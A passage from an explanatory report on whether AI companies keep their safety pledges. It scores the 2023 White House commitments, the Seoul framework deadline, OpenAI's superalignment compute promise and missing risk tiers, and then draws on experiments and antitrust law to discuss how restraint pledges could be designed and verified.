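|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar Institute | Most US cane-sugar refiners | Often, through customers and the Institute's inquiries | Extra sales | None | Lasted about eight years despite some cheating, until a court ruling |
| Responsible Care | 130 firms in 1990, 160 in 1996 | Emissions were public, effort was not | Lower spending on pollution control | None | No better than non-members on pollution, but fewer accidents |
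| Nuclear test moratorium | Three states | Large tests, yes; small underground tests and preparations, often not | Better weapons | One year at first, then open | Held for almost three years, until the Soviet Union openly resumed |
| Recombinant DNA pause | All scientists in the field, by request | Mainly through publication | Being first to a discovery | Open | No known breach; rules replaced it after about seven months |
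| H5N1 pause | 39 signatories | Mainly through publication | Being first to a discovery | 60 days, then open | No known breach; signatories ended it after a year |

The promises in biology held best, but they were also the shortest, and breaking them would have earned the least money. The number of parties explains little by itself. Three states failed to maintain a moratorium that could have benefited them all, while a much larger group of scientists kept theirs. Public data did not guarantee good conduct either. Chemical firms had to report their emissions to the government, yet those that had joined the industry's pledge improved no faster than the others.

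With so few cases, each with its own history, we cannot tell from the table which feature determined whether a promise held. How cases come to light also distorts the comparison. Many cartel samples contain only cartels that prosecutors caught. A secret cartel that never failed may not appear in any of them, which would make cartels look shorter-lived than they are. But an attempt that collapsed after two meetings probably left no records, and leaving out such attempts makes cartels look more durable. Levenstein and Suslow warned that nobody knows how the hidden cartels compare with the known ones.

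The counting method can matter just as much. In one sample of 71 interwar international cartels, the average life was 8.3 years, but it falls to 3.7 years if one counts only the 28 that ended for reasons other than the war. Neither figure is quite right. The first includes some cartels that would have continued if the war had not stopped them, and the second tends to leave out the most durable cartels, since they were the most likely to be still running when the war came.

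A more serious problem with moratoria is that people may agree to them only when they lose little by stopping. The Soviet Union proposed to stop testing when it had just completed a series of tests, and the United States made its offer four days after finishing its own main series in the Pacific. The flu researchers already had their results. These promises were easiest to keep in the first few months, before anyone had a new weapon to try or a new experiment to run, so early compliance is weak evidence of whether they would have held later. How reassuring a company's pause is therefore depends on what the company had just finished when it made the promise, and when it would next have wanted to start.

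## Check how AI companies have kept earlier promises

AI companies have made many public promises about safety since 2023, and outsiders can now check what became of some of them. Few were pledges of restraint. Most committed a company to test its models, publish a document or pay for research, which is far easier than holding back a product. If a company neglects these easier promises, people have reason to doubt its harder ones, but keeping them doesn't show that it would stop a training run.

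### How to score a promise

A reviewer must first decide what would count as keeping the promise. An auditor can check whether two people must approve every transfer of a model's weights, but not whether a company "takes security seriously". *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes three ways to make a company's framework measurable. Reviewers can grade the commitments as written, which leaves much to interpretation. They can also translate each commitment into controls, as financial auditors do. Controls are specific procedures that a company either follows or doesn't. Or reviewers can grade how well developed the company's processes are.

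Reviewers also need to decide what counts as evidence. An audit or an employee's account may show whether a company does what its policy document says. Reviewers who choose the criteria and the evidence before looking at any company are less likely to apply looser standards to the ones they trust.

Five verdicts cover most cases:

- **Kept:** the evidence shows that the company did what it promised, on time.
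- **Broken:** the evidence shows that it did not, or something is missing that outsiders would certainly have seen.
- **No evidence:** the company may have kept the promise without leaving a public trace.
- **Not applicable:** the promise concerns something the company does not do.
- **Not yet due:** the company still has time.

Before marking a promise "broken" rather than "no evidence", a reviewer must ask how likely the company was to leave evidence if it had kept the promise. Suppose a reviewer thinks it 60 percent likely that a company has a programme for catching employees who steal secrets. If 30 percent of companies with such a programme mention it publicly, finding no mention lowers the estimate only to 51 percent. If the promise was instead to publish a report, and the reviewer would find 99 percent of published reports, finding none lowers the estimate from 60 percent to under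 2 percent.

### The White House commitments of 2023

The largest scoring exercise covers eight voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained from fifteen companies in 2023 and from Apple in 2024. These are separate from the accord that AI companies signed with the White House in September 2026. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all sixteen companies on each, using only what the companies themselves had made public by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about 76 percent, and the whole team discussed the rest.

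The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent and Google with 77 percent. Apple came last with 13 percent. The averages for the eight commitments varied even more:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can identify them | 92% |
| Report models' capabilities, limits and risks publicly | 64% |
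| Research risks to society and protect privacy and children | 55% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 53% |
| Have people attack models to find weaknesses (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Help address society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two figures for model-weight security because Wang and colleagues scored Palantir in two ways. Their summary gives an average of 17 percent, with eleven companies at zero, while their detailed results give an average of 23 percent. Palantir, which they did not consider a developer of frontier models, counts as zero in the lower average and gets full marks by default in the higher one.

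Counting "not applicable" as "kept" inflates other scores too. Half of Palantir's 14 points came from commitments that did not apply to it. Without those points, it would have 7 out of a possible 23, or 30 percent instead of 47. Anthropic received all four points for marking audio and image content because it made no audio or image models at the time. Without those four points, it would have scored 77 percent, so the effect on the leading companies is small.

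### One criterion from start to finish

Each company promised to establish a robust programme for detecting insider threats, consistent with the protection it gave its most valuable trade secrets. Wang and colleagues simplified this to whether the company has such a programme for its models or AI services, then looked for public evidence.

Anthropic passed because its Responsible Scaling Policy mentioned an insider-risk programme. OpenAI scored zero. The source listed for that score is an article about the company hiring someone to investigate its employees, which suggests some activity but does not show that OpenAI had a programme. Nvidia and Salesforce sold related services to customers, but neither made clear that it used them to protect its own AI. Palantir passed by default, so Anthropic was the only one of the sixteen companies to pass on evidence.

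This criterion is easier to meet than the promise because it leaves out the word "robust" and the comparison with trade secrets. Anthropic's pass therefore doesn't show that the programme it described worked. The fourteen scores of zero belong under "no evidence", since a company could run an excellent programme without disclosing it.

The same caution applies to most of the scores. Salesforce had carried out 19 internal red-teaming exercises, but received no point for them because it had not shown that they covered the required risks. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. But for each criterion on weight security, at least one company had public evidence of meeting it, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

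Some scores may be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when the company also did something that worked against it. Meta, for example, received the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The team also refined its criteria while scoring, which helped resolve disagreements but made the results depend more on its own judgement.

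The companies sometimes judged themselves more favourably than Wang and colleagues did. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who report security flaws but did not specify that they covered its AI systems. Anthropic published a page listing what it had done on each of its commitments, and the researchers recommended the page as a model for other companies.

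They also found that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 percent, while the other companies averaged 41 percent. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the eight that signed two months later. These findings largely overlap, because the Forum's six members were all among the first seven. The seventh, Inflection, scored only 37 percent, so signing early does not by itself seem to show commitment. Forum members may keep more of their promises, or they may have more staff to write about what they do.

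These scores don't measure how much the promises changed what companies did. Every company met the indicator for reporting its models' capabilities, but companies advertise what their products can do even without a promise. Unlike the studies of Responsible Care, this one had no obvious comparison group, because nearly every leading American developer had signed.

### The Seoul deadline

The White House commitments mostly had no deadline. But the sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 all said they would publish safety frameworks before the next summit in France, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

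METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Ten were original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. All ten had published a framework by the time the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025, though xAI's was still a draft. The other two companies, Magic and Nvidia, had joined later. METR also keeps a list of the frameworks, called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

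That leaves IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and the Chinese company Zhipu. A looser definition of a framework might move one or two of them into the first group. But the companies promised to publish their frameworks, so if nobody can find one, that is strong evidence that the company missed the deadline. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still urged Mistral and Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, to publish full frameworks.

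Mistral objected to the whole index. It told the news site Axios that the index penalised companies like Mistral for releasing their model weights openly, which lets customers add whatever safety controls they need. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also quotes Mistral's warning against letting a few companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone. This argument supports a different kind of safety policy, but it doesn't address Mistral's promise to publish a framework.

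The frameworks were often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 weighted criteria to compare all twelve with risk-management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent (Cohere) to 34 percent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, so much of the shortfall did not come from unsolved technical problems.

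These percentages measure only what the companies promised. They still matter for compliance because a vague promise is hard to break. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing major steps, including a pause in development. All scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. Stelling and colleagues concluded that outsiders would struggle to determine whether companies had kept such commitments. A company could therefore meet the Seoul deadline with a document so vague that outsiders could hardly judge whether the company later followed it.

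The pledge of restraint in the Seoul text has fared worse than the deadline. By June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their promises to pause unilaterally. Anthropic's rewrite of its RSP is the clearest example. The institute's seven reviewers called this moving the goalposts. Axios noted that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns, so their low grades reflect a demanding standard. Others can check the changes to the companies' texts more easily than the grades.

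### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means computing power, mostly time on specialised chips, and it was the resource OpenAI's other teams wanted most.

The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded it and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, interviewed six people familiar with the team's work, who all said that it had never received anything close to the promised computing power and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for more. They spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their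 shares in the company. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

The promise specified 20 percent, but nobody had settled how to calculate it. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or very little until the last year. The method makes a large difference, because 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had already secured could be a much smaller share of what it later used. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023, it would owe the team 20 units over four years. If it used 100 units in the first year and doubled its use each year, it would use 1,500 units in total, and the team would get 1.3 percent of them.

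A New Yorker investigation later put the team's actual share at 1 to 2 percent, according to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. That would be well short of the 5 percent due in the first year if the computing power were split evenly over four years. But if OpenAI had planned to provide most of it in the fourth year, the promise was not due until July 2027, after the team closed.

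OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. After Leike's criticism, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, thanked him for his work and wrote that OpenAI had to keep strengthening its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. OpenAI later said that the 20 percent had been for safety work across the whole company and that it was still honouring the commitment.

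The announcement had introduced the team and the computing power together, so most readers would have assumed that the computing power was for the team. On that reading, OpenAI had broken the promise by the time it disbanded the team, which had not received most of the computing power. On OpenAI's reading, the verdict is "no evidence", because outsiders cannot tell how much computing power the company has spent on safety or which projects it counts. Although the promise named a percentage, it was open to interpretation because OpenAI had not said what the percentage was of, who would receive the computing power or when.

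### The missing risk tiers

OpenAI made a more easily checked promise in its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026. The company said it would assess every new model for four kinds of danger: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. For each danger, it would place the model in one of three risk tiers, each requiring particular safeguards.

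OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that none of the accompanying safety documents gave a tier for any of the four dangers. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, had noticed the omission.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied with the law. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to serious risks. It said the newer document explained how its practices matched legal requirements. OpenAI had published a good deal, including its finding that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's highest danger level for cyberattacks. But the Midas Project pointed out that the older framework does not cover loss of control, so those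 assessments could not replace the missing tier for that danger.

The missing tiers are strong evidence that OpenAI had not published them by mid-September 2026, but weaker evidence that it had not assigned them, since it could have done so internally.

This promise also differs from a pledge of restraint because the state can enforce it. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size. Stelling and colleagues also noted that it remained legally unclear what counts as violating one's own framework. A company may still break an enforceable promise if the penalty is low and uncertain.

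### Which promises companies kept

The costs in this table are rough judgements.

| Promise | Likely cost | Could outsiders check? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report models' capabilities (White House) | Low | Yes | All 16 companies did |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws (White House) | Low | Yes | Average score of 34% |
| Run an insider-threat programme (White House) | Moderate | Hardly | One company showed evidence; no evidence for 14; not applicable to one |
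| Publish a safety framework by the Paris summit (Seoul) | Low | Yes | 10 of 16, counting one draft |
| Give 20 percent of secured computing power to superalignment (OpenAI) | High | No | Broken on the natural reading; no evidence on OpenAI's |
| Assign risk tiers to new models (OpenAI) | Low | If published | None published for three releases |

Companies seem to have kept promises more often when doing so took few resources and outsiders could see the result, but there are exceptions. A company that pays for reports of flaws has good reason to publicize it, so Wang and colleagues were surprised to find that eight companies scored no points for that commitment. OpenAI did not publish the risk tiers, although that promise was specific and would have taken few resources to keep.

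Visibility also distorts the comparison. Outsiders can confirm that a company has published a framework but often cannot confirm that it has protected its model weights, so promises to publish would score higher even if companies kept both kinds of promise equally often.

The sample is also much smaller than 480 scores might suggest. The scores cover sixteen companies, several of which also signed at Seoul, and each company's habits affect all thirty of its scores. Both promises traced in detail were made by OpenAI, and people investigated them because something appeared to have gone wrong. If a company kept 70 percent of its promises, two chosen at random would both be broken 9 percent of the time. The chance is much higher if journalists and watchdogs choose them, so these two cases cannot show how often OpenAI keeps its promises, or whether it does so less often than its rivals.

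## Write a pledge that is more likely to hold

Clearer wording could have prevented the dispute over OpenAI's computing promise, but wording alone doesn't remove the temptation to race. A company can also choose whom its pledge depends on, who checks it, what happens after a breach and how the promise ends. Each choice has drawbacks, and competition law restricts some of the most useful choices.

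### Make the pledge depend on others

A conditional pledge can include a minimum-participation clause, under which the promise binds nobody until enough companies have signed. In the earlier example, each of four companies could spend 10 on safety, and every 10 spent was worth 4 to each of them. If the clause requires all four to sign, each gains 6 when they all do and nothing when any of them refuses, so each has a reason to sign. But a single refusal, for whatever reason, prevents the pledge from taking effect.

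If the clause requires only three developers to sign, the agreement survives one refusal. Each signer gives up 10 and receives 12, a gain of 2. The fourth developer receives 12 without giving up anything, and it has no reason to join because it would give up 10 to receive only 4 more. A low minimum is therefore more likely to produce some restraint, but less than a high minimum would produce if it were met.

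*Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Reischmann, 2015) tested conditional promises with 195 people in Heidelberg, mostly students. Groups of five played 20 rounds. In each round, every player had 10 points to keep or put into a joint project, and each contribution gave each of the five players 6 points. Players in some groups just chose whether to contribute, while those in others could make their contribution conditional on at least one, two, three or four others contributing. A computer then found the largest set of contributors that satisfied everyone's conditions and made those players contribute.

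Over the later rounds, players contributed 93 percent of the time when they could set conditions and 60 percent when they could not. In another version, each player had a 20 percent chance of getting no benefit from the project, and nobody knew which other players would get none. Players who did benefit contributed 81 percent of the time with conditions and 53 percent without. Reischmann and Oechssler (2018), in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, stressed that conditional offers can be free of risk, since a player can set a condition that ensures they won't lose by cooperating.

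These promises were binding because the computer carried them out. The experiment shows that conditions can remove the fear of cooperating alone, but not whether companies would keep a conditional promise they could break. Conditions also made withdrawals spread. In the version with uncertainty, contributions fell sharply at the end, and Reischmann explained that when more than one player withdrew, the others' conditions were usually no longer met.

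### Agree on one rule for everyone

*Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation* (Schmidt and Ockenfels, 2021) reports an experiment that tested promises with and without enforcement. Groups of four in Munich negotiated before playing a public goods game. The players differed in how much money they had and how much they gained from the public good.

Some groups negotiated individual commitments, with each player choosing a contribution. Others tried to agree on a package that set a different amount for each player, and any participant could veto it. The remaining groups negotiated a uniform minimum, and the lowest figure anyone proposed applied to everyone in the negotiation. The table gives averages as a percentage of the contribution that would have been best for the group.

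| What players negotiated | Contributed, binding promises | Promised, non-binding | Contributed, non-binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual commitments | 45% | 65% | 34% |
| Tailored package | 48% | 25% | 34% |
| Uniform minimum | 83% | 78% | 52% |

A uniform minimum worked best in both cases. Without enforcement, it produced higher contributions than the other two designs did with enforcement. But players still gave much less than they had promised, so a good rule only partly substitutes for a binding one.

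The rule works because a cautious player who makes a more generous proposal also commits the others to give more. Suppose our four companies propose minimums of 8, 6, 5 and 4, so each must spend 4. If the most reluctant company raises its proposal to 5, it pays 1 more, but so do the other three. The extra 4 is worth 1.6 to each company, so each gains 0.6, including the reluctant one. If it raised only its own contribution, it would pay 1 and get back 0.4.

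Tailored packages mostly failed because the players could not agree on one. When promises were binding, only 43 percent of negotiations over tailored packages succeeded. The players had no obvious fair division to settle on, and each preferred a package in which the others gave more. In a separate test with identical players, the tailored and uniform designs did equally well. AI companies differ greatly in wealth and computing power, so they may find it easier to agree on one limit for all than on a separate limit for each company.

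The drawback of a uniform limit is that the least willing participant sets its level. Schmidt and Ockenfels therefore suggested starting climate negotiations with a club of major countries and extending the agreement later. By the same logic, three leading developers might achieve more with a demanding limit than sixteen with a limit that the least willing of them would accept. However, a small club is more exposed to competition from companies outside it, and a uniform limit burdens some members more than others. A cap on the size of training runs, for example, is hardest on the company with the most chips.

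### Say who moves first

Suppose company A promises to pause once B has paused, and B promises to pause once A has. If both keep racing, neither has broken its promise. In Reischmann's game, the computer avoided this problem by always selecting the largest group of willing contributors. Companies have no such computer, and each may prefer to wait until it sees the other stop.

A company that requires too many others to take part can also prevent an agreement it would have liked. In one of Reischmann's examples, three players each offer to contribute if at least three others do, and two more refuse to contribute at all. Nobody contributes, even though the three would have gained by contributing together. If each of them had asked for only two others, all three would have contributed.

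A demanding standard of proof has a similar effect, as with Anthropic's duty to match its rivals' safeguards. A pledge is less likely to stall if it names the rivals it depends on and the evidence it requires, and if an outsider announces on a fixed date whether enough of them have signed. All the promises can then take effect at once. Alternatively, one company can pause briefly without conditions and extend the pause only if rivals follow, risking the loss of a few weeks if none do.

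### Make breaches visible without raising false alarms

Companies respond to evidence about their rivals, and that evidence can be wrong. In *Collusion as public monitoring becomes noisy*, Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009) found that players in a repeated game cooperated less as the signals about each other's behaviour became less accurate. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the computer sometimes reversed a player's choice, in most versions one time in eight. The other player saw the resulting action but not the intended one. When the payoffs could make cooperation worthwhile, people still often cooperated, and the successful strategies did not retaliate after a single defection.

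A rough calculation shows why patience helps. Take the earlier monthly payoffs of 5 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint and 1 for mutual racing, with next month counting for 90 percent of this one. Suppose a monthly inspection of one developer catches cheating with probability *q* but wrongly accuses an honest developer with probability *f*. If any accusation starts a permanent race, the developer does better by keeping its promise only when

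*q* ≥ 1/9 + 2*f*.

With no false accusations, an 11 percent monthly chance of detecting a violation is enough for the promise to hold. If one honest month in ten produces a false accusation, that chance must rise to 31 percent. The total value of keeping the promise also falls from 30 to about 20.5, and two honest developers can expect a false accusation to start a race within about ten months. So a pledge should make a first accusation grounds for an inquiry, much as the sugar refiners did.

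How accurate the evidence can be depends on what the pledge restricts:

| Activity | What outsiders can see | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | The product itself, immediately | Models that the company keeps for its own use |
| Adding computing power | Data-centre construction, power supply, large chip purchases | Whether the chips train a new model or serve customers |
| Training a model | Little, unless the company, a cloud provider or an insider discloses it | When a run began, how large it is and what it is for |
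| Using a model internally | Almost nothing | How much the model speeds up the company's research |

A promise not to release a model is therefore the easiest to check. But a company that keeps this promise could still use the model to build a stronger one, so the promises that are hardest to check may matter more.

Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a company with access similar to an employee's, could narrow this gap. Amodei proposed them as the first of three steps in September 2026, and Anthropic committed to the idea without waiting for its rivals. By November it had begun working with such evaluators, and Amodei wanted legislation to require them at all frontier companies.

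An evaluator of this kind could examine computing schedules and training logs, talk to engineers, and notice a forbidden run before it produced a model. In the earlier example of a run hidden for four months, the total lag was seven months, one month too long for restraint to hold with the original payoffs. If an evaluator found the run after one month, the lag would fall to four months, and restraint would hold.

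The company must let outside evaluators see secrets that competitors and foreign governments would like to have. It will therefore want to control what the evaluators publish, as Anthropic did with METR, and this can prevent rivals from learning whether it kept its pledge. A pledge can reduce this problem by specifying in advance that the evaluators will publish a short finding, such as "kept", "broken" or "unable to verify", which the company may not edit. Rivals would learn whether the company had kept its promise but very little about its technology.

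Evaluators may also become reluctant to criticise a company that pays them or can dismiss them. It would be safer if an independent body chose and paid them, and the company could not dismiss them during the pledge. We have no experimental evidence on whether embedded evaluators make AI companies keep promises. Outside certification did little for Responsible Care, whereas the nuclear operators' institute had the backing of a regulator.

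### Review conduct as well as promises

Rivals and outside experts could also grade how ambitious each pledge is and how well the company keeps it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) studied this in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, where 195 students in Magdeburg played a variation on their earlier chip game in groups of five.

Each player had five chips worth €0.10 and fifteen worth €1. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If a group contributed 50 chips or fewer, each member lost €20. Above 50, the chance of this loss fell steadily and reached zero at 100, when everyone had contributed all their chips. Players chose a group target, announced individual pledges and then contributed in two stages. They could see every pledge and contribution.

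In some groups, each player also graded the others from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), and everyone saw the average grades. The grades had no effect on earnings. Depending on the group, this review took place before players contributed, between the two stages or at the end.

| Measure | Effect of review |
|---|---|
| Targets that players proposed | Rose by about 13 chips, from 79, when the review came before or after contributing; no significant effect between the stages |
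| Pledges | Rose somewhat with all three timings, on weaker evidence |
| Contributions | Rose by at most 19 percent, which may have been chance (*P* = 0.112) |

The review therefore raised players' stated goals more reliably than their contributions. Contributions rose most when the review came at the end, when it could affect them only because players expected it. If the effect was real, it reduced the average chance of the loss from 84 to 62 percent. Groups that held the review earlier contributed about as much as those with no review.

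What earned a good grade also depended on when the grading took place. Before anyone had contributed, players gave better grades to those who pledged more. Between the stages, only contributions mattered. At the end, players with high pledges got worse grades than others who had contributed the same amount, apparently because they had fallen short of their promises. Reviewers who grade companies' policy documents may similarly reward ambitious language, but after the pledge period they can compare that language with what the companies did.

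All contributions were visible even in the groups without a review. The experiment therefore measures what public judgement adds when everyone already has the facts. An AI review that uncovered new facts might do more, but the reviewers would also have a harder job, because a company's contributions can't be counted as easily as a player's. Other laboratory versions of pledge-and-review have given more encouraging results, possibly because they let cooperative players test their partners at little risk.

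A review takes little effort, and Barrett and Dannenberg found no sign that it harmed cooperation. They recommended combining it with other measures because it did not change how free riders behaved. The eleven most successful groups had hardly any players who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage. The six worst groups averaged more than one and a half such players, and their more cooperative members responded by giving less in the second stage.

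### Keep each step small and plan the ending

A company that promises a year's pause risks losing most of a year to a rival that cheats. If two companies pause for two months at a time and continue only after an evaluator has checked both, neither can lose much more than one period plus the time it takes to restart. Shorter pauses also limit what a company can gain from a single breach. In the Magdeburg game, members of successful groups gave an average of 12.6 chips in the first stage, and members of failed groups gave 5.8. These figures don't prove that early contributions caused success, but they suggest that the first step should be large enough for others to notice.

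Frequent stops and restarts waste money, and each pause has to last long enough for someone to verify it. A developer might also comply with five two-month pauses and break the sixth because it is about to automate its own research.

An end date makes a promise easier to give and forces the company to reconsider it. But in a prisoner's dilemma, restraint can unravel before a known end date, and companies can prepare a large training run to start as soon as the pledge expires. To reduce these risks, the pledge can renew automatically unless the company gives public notice some months ahead. This gives rivals time to prepare, which the United States did not have when the nuclear test moratorium ended. However, a company may have to keep an outdated rule during the notice period.

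### Give the company something to lose

A company can back its pledge with a deposit that it loses if it is caught breaking the pledge. Schmidt and Ockenfels mention theoretical work on using deposits to support cooperation where institutions are weak. To deter cheating, the deposit must be larger than the gain from cheating divided by the chance of getting caught. If breaking a pledge would earn a company $1 billion and an evaluator would catch half of all breaches, the deposit must exceed $2 billion.

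A deposit makes part of the pledge enforceable. Nobody can force the company to stop training, but the independent agent holding the money can pay it to someone else if the company breaks the pledge. The company therefore has reason to dispute what counts as a breach, and an honest company may lose billions through an error. Rivals would gain from making accusations if they received the deposit, so it is better to send it to a fund from which no AI company benefits. Even a large deposit fails if executives believe winning the race is worth hundreds of billions.

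A company can also put its directors' reputations behind a pledge by requiring the board to hold a recorded vote and publish its reasons before breaking or changing it. In the Ohio State experiment, pairs of students talked themselves out of their promises in private, and a recorded vote would make such reasoning harder to hide. A listed company could repeat the pledge in its filings to financial regulators, where investors may sue over knowingly false statements. These measures slow sensible changes as well as bad ones, and they don't stop a board whose directors all want to race and are willing to say so.

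Employees are often the first to know about a breach, especially one that involves internal use. If 20 employees learn of a breach and each independently has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. The real chance may be much lower because colleagues influence one another and many, like Kahn's anonymous sources, fear losing their jobs or shares. A pledge should therefore name someone outside management who can receive reports, and promise that employees who report to that person will keep their jobs and shares. Some reports will be mistaken, and some may expose trade secrets, so the recipient needs to be able to investigate them confidentially.

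### Stay within competition law

Competition law treats an agreement among rivals differently from a decision that each makes alone. American courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, almost automatically. They judge many others by the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. In the 1978 National Society of Professional Engineers case, the Supreme Court rejected an association's argument that public safety required it to stop engineers from bidding against one another. Developers that agreed to slow down would have to explain why their safety argument was different.

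Four subscribers to AI services have already sued (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They filed the case in California on 18 September 2026 and want to pursue it for paying subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies reached an illegal agreement when Amodei called for a slowdown and the other companies' leaders publicly endorsed it the same day. They argue that slower progress would give subscribers less for their money. They don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

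The case shows a conflict between law and game theory. "We will slow down if you do" protects a company from being the only one to stop, but it also reads like an offer. If a rival publicly accepts, a plaintiff can cite the exchange as evidence of an agreement. An unconditional pledge is legally safer, but it leaves the company at greater risk of slowing down alone.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for one before starting work. In October, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the industry's request for an exemption a ruse and proposed its own structure for safety talks. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies later approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated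 slowdown.

The headline's "moat" is a barrier that protects established companies from new competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, also doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Senator Josh Hawley said at a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Another senior US official was more open, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

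That official's remark appears in Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, whose headline gives the European view. EU law specifically forbids agreements that limit technical development unless they meet strict conditions, including giving consumers a fair share of the benefit. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers would say that their agreement prevents harm, whereas the carmakers' agreement held back a technology that reduced it. The case still shows that an agreement about the pace of technology can be illegal even if it doesn't fix prices.

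Companies can reduce the legal risk in several ways, none of which removes it. They can make separate, unconditional pledges for their own stated reasons, without discussing the pledges beforehand. They can give sensitive information to an independent evaluator instead of to one another. In the United States, they can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan, though private plaintiffs could still sue.

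Most of the unnamed antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, and many favoured guidance or a business review letter. One warned that industries had often used safety as a pretext for standards that reduced competition. Another cited the engineers' case to argue that enforcers should never trade competition for other benefits. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not survey the profession, but its panellists came from across the political spectrum.

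A government can remove more of the problem by setting the limit itself, because each company then obeys the state instead of making a deal with its rivals. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) points out that much of what Amodei requested became law in Europe in August 2025. Companies are not automatically protected just because a government invites them to a meeting. Officials would need to supervise the talks and state clearly what the companies may agree on.

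### A weak clause and a stronger one

The following invented clause sounds responsible but requires almost nothing:

> We will consider pausing frontier development if we conclude that our models pose a catastrophic risk and our competitors are taking comparable measures.

A stronger version might read as follows, with dates and amounts that serve only as examples:

> 1. From 1 March to 30 April 2027, we will not run any training that uses more computing power than we used for Model M, whether the model is for internal use or release.
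> 2. The limit will continue until 31 August if Evaluator E confirms by 15 April that at least two of Companies B, C and D are keeping the same limit. This paragraph takes effect only after the Justice Department states that it does not intend to challenge it.
> 3. Evaluator E will have full access to our computing records. Each month it will publish a finding of kept, broken or unable to verify. We may not edit the finding or dismiss the evaluator.
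> 4. Employees may report suspected breaches to Evaluator E without losing their jobs or shares.
> 5. If Evaluator E finds a breach and an independent panel confirms it, our deposit of $3 billion will go to a fund that supports no AI company.
> 6. We may change or end this promise only by a recorded board vote, with published reasons and 60 days' notice. Any limit still in force on 31 August will renew for six months unless we give that notice.

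| Change | Why it helps | What it costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Will not run" replaces "will consider" | The company can no longer keep its word merely by thinking about a pause | It must stop even if its executives change their minds |
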